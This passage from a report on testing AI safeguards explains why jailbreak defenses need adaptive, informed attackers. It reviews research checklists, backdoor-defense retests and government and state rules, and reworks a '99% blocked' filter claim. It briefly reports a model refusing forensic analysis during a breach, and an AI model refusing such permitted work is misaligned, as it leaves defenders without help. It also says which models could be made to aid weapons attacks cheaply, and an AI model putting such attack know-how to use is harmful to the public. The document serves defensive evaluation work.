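Blocking simple attempts still has some value here. Suppose only five of the people asking are serious and each tries once. A defense that stops 99% of attempts leaves about a 5% chance that any of them succeeds. But serious people are unlikely to stop after one try. With 100 independent tries each, the chance rises above 99%, even if they learn nothing from their failures. These are the chances of getting a useful answer, which is only one step toward a weapon, and not the chances of an attack.

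Two very different defenses can also both stop 99% of attempts. One might stop 99% of attempts by every kind of attacker, while another might stop all 9,900 attempts by curious beginners and none of the 100 by skilled attackers. The two could prevent similar losses from fraud, but the second would be much worse for weapons, because the people it fails to stop are probably those most able to use the answer.

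Attackers can also choose which model to ask. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of making a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks FAR.AI tried, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for under $300. With fraud, every model that resists still raises costs for some criminals, but when a harm needs only one success, protection depends mostly on the least resistant model that is capable enough to help.

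Preparing for the worst case everywhere would also cause problems. Cisco Talos reports that during a breach at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyze forensic data, which delayed the response. Such refusals may be acceptable if they keep a model from helping with biological weapons, but they are harder to justify when the worst likely outcome of a request is a few more spam messages.

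## Proposed standards for testing

Some attackers give up after one refusal, while others keep rewording a request until it works, so an attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. Researchers, government bodies and lawmakers have all proposed rules for testing AI systems. The researchers' proposals are the most specific about the attacker but are not binding, while California's law is binding but lets developers choose which attacker to test against.

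### Attacking the finished defense

In their 2019 guide for people who defend image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues ask designers to begin with a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defense works. The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the designers' claims. If designers claim that a defense resists changes up to a certain size, an attack that needs larger changes doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defense has little practical use.

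The guide states that there is no reason to study an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner included one in their 2017 retest of ten detectors only to show that some failed even against such a weak attacker. According to the guide, they regretted not making this explicit and asked other researchers not to cite the 2017 paper to justify such tests.

Attacks must also target the whole defense at once. If a company puts a filter in front of a chatbot, an attack counts only if the same message gets past the filter and makes the chatbot give a harmful answer. The most demanding rule is that designers must show that their defense stops every attack that might work. Nobody can run every possible attack, so designers have to work out how their defense could fail and build attacks that exploit those weaknesses.

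An attack can fail because the defense is good or because the attack is faulty. Much of the guide is a checklist for telling the difference:

- Allow larger changes to the image. The attack should succeed more often, and eventually every time.
- Double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first run stopped too early.
- Run the attack on a similar model without the defense. It should succeed.
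- Try random noise, and attacks that use less information about the model. They should do worse than the white-box attack.
- Run any newly invented attack on defenses that others have already broken. It should break them too.

Similar checks work for language models. Running an attack without the defense, for example, showed that the static attack was useless on GPT-5 Mini.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the list mechanically. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known in 2019, did not satisfy them all.

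### Informed people and simple attacks

For language models, Nasr and colleagues want human testers as well as programs to attack each defense, and they want companies to tell the testers about every defense in the system. Their own competition did not meet this standard, since nobody told the competitors that a defense might be running. Few academic researchers can pay hundreds of testers, so Nasr and colleagues advise them to spend time attacking their own defenses by hand. They also recommend publishing the code and giving outsiders an easy way to try the defense.

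They warn designers not to optimize a defense to beat automated attacks. A defense adjusted until one particular search fails may work only against that search.

Abad and colleagues recommend testing backdoor defenses against simple attacks as well as worst-case and adaptive ones. They found that a defense that can handle harder attacks doesn't always stop simple ones. In one of their retests, BadNets, an attack from 2017, still worked 93.8% of the time against a defense that screens the training data. They also prefer testing against a few different kinds of attack to testing against many similar ones.

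They also want designers to publish their code, report running time with and without the defense, and report accuracy when there is no backdoor. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported accuracy on ordinary inputs. Leaving it out can hide a serious loss of accuracy. When Abad and colleagues tested defenses on ImageNet, all but one either left the backdoor working or made the model almost useless on ordinary images.

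### Guidance from public bodies

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI, intended as a basis for later standards. It is a non-binding report, numbered AI 100-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST recommends that people who propose a defense also try to break it, including with attacks they did not have in mind when they designed it. It cautions that current tests may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. Because a test describes a system at one moment, NIST also suggests continuing to test after release.

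The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, also voluntary, dates from February 2025. It proposes five steps for developers who want to prevent misuse of a model:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, preferably including which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards, including any that control who can use the system and any that keep the others effective over time.
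3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence is sufficient, write down why, and share the reasons with outside reviewers.

The institute accepts static tests as one kind of evidence, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks. A developer could therefore complete all five steps with weak attacks, but the written assumptions would make the weakness easier for a reviewer to notice.

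The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) contains more detailed official commitments. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

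Companies that sign these commitments promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure," with jailbreaks and harmful retraining as examples. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin in case someone gets around the safeguards. An appendix, as summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires testers to try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as likely misusers could. The commitments describe the attacker in general terms and don't set a number of attempts or hours.

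The Code is more specific about independent evaluators. Companies must give some of them free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can attack both to measure how much the safeguards help. A company may not train on the evaluators' attacks without permission, which helps keep those attacks useful for later tests. It also can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

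Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining its test methods and results. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples would probably reveal a test that consisted almost entirely of one trick, but they couldn't show which other attacks the company should have tried.

### What state laws require

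California's SB 53 requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists the topics the framework must cover, including safeguards against catastrophic risks and the use of outsiders to assess how well those safeguards work. None of the listed topics covers what an attacker in the tests should know or what resources the attacker should have.

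The framework must also describe how the developer uses national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices," according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). This could eventually bring adaptive testing into the framework if a recognized standard required it.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 doesn't require a developer's commitments to be sufficient. On its reading, a developer could write that it does almost nothing about a risk, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. If so, a developer could also rely on static tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 companies' frameworks, finds that new legislation increasingly relies on these documents,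 so the problem may extend beyond California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these requirements specifies what kind of attacker to test against, so an audit could confirm that a company had followed its framework even if the framework called only for static tests.

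| Proposal | Who tests | What the attacker knows | Attacker's budget | Role of outsiders | What to publish or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (advice) | Designers | The whole defense | Enough to find the best attack | Can rerun the tests | Threat model, attack settings, code and model |
| Nasr and colleagues (advice) | Designers and red-teamers | Details of every defense | Large | Attack the defense by hand | Code and an easy way to try the defense |
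| Abad and colleagues (advice) | Designers | Varies, but some attackers know the defense | Not set | Not set | Code, running time and ordinary accuracy |
| NIST (advice) | Designers | Not set | Not set | Optional red-teaming and bug bounties | Not set |
| AI Security Institute (advice) | Developers | Developer states its assumptions | Developer states its assumptions | Gather or assess evidence | Reasons for relying on the safeguards, with sensitive parts removed |
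| European Commission Code (voluntary) | Companies that sign | Not set | Should reflect likely misusers | Free access for some evaluators | Full report to the AI Office |
| SB 53 (law) | Large developers | Not set | Not set | Developer describes how it uses them | Safety framework and transparency report |
| RAISE Act (law from 2027) | Large developers | No known rule | No known rule | No known rule | Safety framework and incident reports |
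| SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Large developers | No known rule | No known rule | Annual independent audit | Not compared here |

### Rewriting "our filter blocks 99% of jailbreaks"

Suppose a company claims that its filter blocks 99% of jailbreak prompts, having sent 100 published prompts through it once each and seen 99 blocked. The claim is accurate for those prompts, but the sample is small, and the true share of similar prompts that get through could be as high as 5.4%. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) recommends reporting this kind of uncertainty, which it says researchers rarely do.

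After a better test, the company might write the following, in which all the figures are invented:

> From November 9 to 20, 2026, ten outside testers attacked version 3.1 of our filter, which was running in front of our chatbot. They knew the filter's design and training data but did not have its parameters. After each message they saw either the chatbot's answer or a notice that the filter had blocked the message, with no score or reason. They tried to get answers to 200 harmful requests, with up to 300 attempts per request, 400 hours of work in total and $5,000 of computing. They got harmful answers to 46 of the 200 requests (23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 29%). Two people checked every success. A similar group with the same budget got harmful answers to 170 requests when the filter was off. The filter also blocked 120 of 10,000 harmless messages (1.2%). We have not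 tested attackers who have the filter's parameters or more time.

The new result is consistent with the old one, because the filter can block 99% of old prompts on a single try while informed people who keep trying still get past it on 23% of requests. The comparison with the filter off shows that the filter made a large difference, which neither figure shows alone.

Readers need the description of feedback to judge when the result applies. If the company later adds explanations to its blocking notices, attackers will have more to learn from and may succeed more often. Readers also need the date and version number, because a change to the chatbot could make the result out of date even if the filter stays the same.

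The company also needs to report false alarms, because a filter that blocks every message stops all jailbreaks. Suppose users send ten million messages a day and one in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt. A filter with a 1.2% false alarm rate would block about 120,000 harmless messages a day. Even if it caught 990 of the 1,000 jailbreak attempts, more than 99% of the messages it blocked would be harmless. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how accuracy on ordinary inputs changes as a defense becomes stricter, so that readers can compare different settings.

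An advertisement has no room for all this, but it could say: "In November 2026, informed testers got past our filter on 23% of harmful requests within 300 tries per request. The filter wrongly blocked 1.2% of harmless messages."

### Cost

Adaptive tests take more work than sending a list of prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate that PAIR may need 60 responses each from the target, the attacking model and the judge for a single request. A test with 200 requests could therefore need 36,000 responses. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that testing with many people is also expensive.

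Designers can save other researchers time by publishing their code. According to Carlini and colleagues, the team that retested nine image defenses in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them. Small tests can also create work for other researchers. Beyer and colleagues found that some teams save computing by testing only 40 or 50 prompts. Anyone who wants a fair comparison then has to rerun the earlier methods on the same prompts.

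Some adaptive tests are cheap. In the study of AI agents described earlier, an attack on an image defense cost at most $3.74. Weak defenses are usually the cheapest to test because the attack succeeds early, while testing a strong defense uses up the whole budget. Small companies may still struggle to pay skilled testers. The EU Code lets them ask the AI Office for support and submit less detailed reports.

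### Comparing results

If each team designs its own attack, a success rate of 20% against one defense and 40% against another doesn't show which defense is stronger. NIST acknowledges that researchers' different assumptions and methods routinely make their results impossible to compare.

Even when two papers use the same attack, their success rates could differ by ten percentage points entirely because of software settings. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several settings that a careful researcher might choose. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% when the model had a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and was 47% without one. In a test on Llama 2, mishandling an invisible space character lowered the success rate by 28%.

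Developers can run a standard attack with identical settings to compare systems, and a separate adaptive test to support a claim of security. NIST also recommends plotting robustness against accuracy. A defense that improves both is clearly better, but if it improves one and worsens the other, the better choice depends on what the system is for.

### Deciding when to stop

When a tester fails to break a defense, critics can always say the tester should have tried harder. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker, which gives no stopping point. Their advice to double the number of steps helps testers decide when to stop an automated attack. If the success rate rises from 20% to 23% after one doubling and stays at 23% after the next, more steps of the same attack probably won't help much, though a different attack might.

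A threat model can provide a limit. The jailbreak in the earlier example takes skilled people 200 hours on average to find. Testers would need about 600 hours to have a 95% chance of finding it, since 1 − e^(−600/200) ≈ 0.95.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects testing to a decision about release. It presents an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and a risk model converts that effort into expected harm. Testing could then stop once further results were unlikely to change the decision. The risk model is the weak point, because someone has to estimate how many people would make that effort and what they would do if they succeeded.

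### Publishing attacks

A detailed report can help attackers as well as defenders. Nasr and colleagues accept that people could misuse their attack algorithm, but they argue that withholding it would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. This argument is strongest for methods and results, and it doesn't require publishing every successful prompt. The rewritten filter claim contains no successful prompts.

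Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives samples from the tests, and outside evaluators can publish their findings after giving the company time to respond. The company may ask for more than 30 business days if publication would materially increase the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full reasoning with relevant outsiders and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. In September 2025, it also published work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting the process for reporting software flaws so that security researchers can report flaws in AI safeguards.

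A delay does little for a model that people have already downloaded.

### Defining harm and success

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) questions whether researchers can define language-model security clearly enough to measure it. Attacks on image classifiers have a fixed size limit and a clear measure of success, but a jailbreak can use any wording, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. For example, if a user pastes in a harmful text and asks the chatbot to repeat it, the answer is harmful but tells the user nothing new.

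Automated judges add further errors. Some count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool both the defense and the judge, so testers record a successful attack as a failure. A designer could guarantee a perfect score by building the testers' judge into the defense. Companies also change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

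These problems make precise percentages less reliable, but they aren't a reason to prefer static tests, which use the same judges and definitions of harm. Rando and colleagues accept that an attack on a loosely defined problem can be worth demonstrating when the potential harm is clear. For scientific work, they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions.

Some prompt injection tests already fit this description, because a program can check whether an agent sent money to the wrong account. The filter company could limit part of its claim to tasks that a program can check. A narrow problem can still be hard. Defending against small changes to images is about as well defined as security problems get, but Rando and colleagues consider it largely unsolved after a decade of research.

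### Changes in practice

In image research, adaptive tests went from rare to nearly universal between 2017 and 2020, which shows that testing habits can change quickly. The increase began before Carlini and colleagues published their guide, so the guide can't be the only cause.

Testing of language models has shown signs of a similar change since 2025. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 system cards include adaptive tests, and SecPO was tested with the attack that had broken its predecessor. All of these tests came after the paper by Nasr and colleagues.

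These tests don't meet all the proposed standards. They also come from large companies and researchers who already specialize in adaptive attacks, so smaller developers may not have changed their testing as much.
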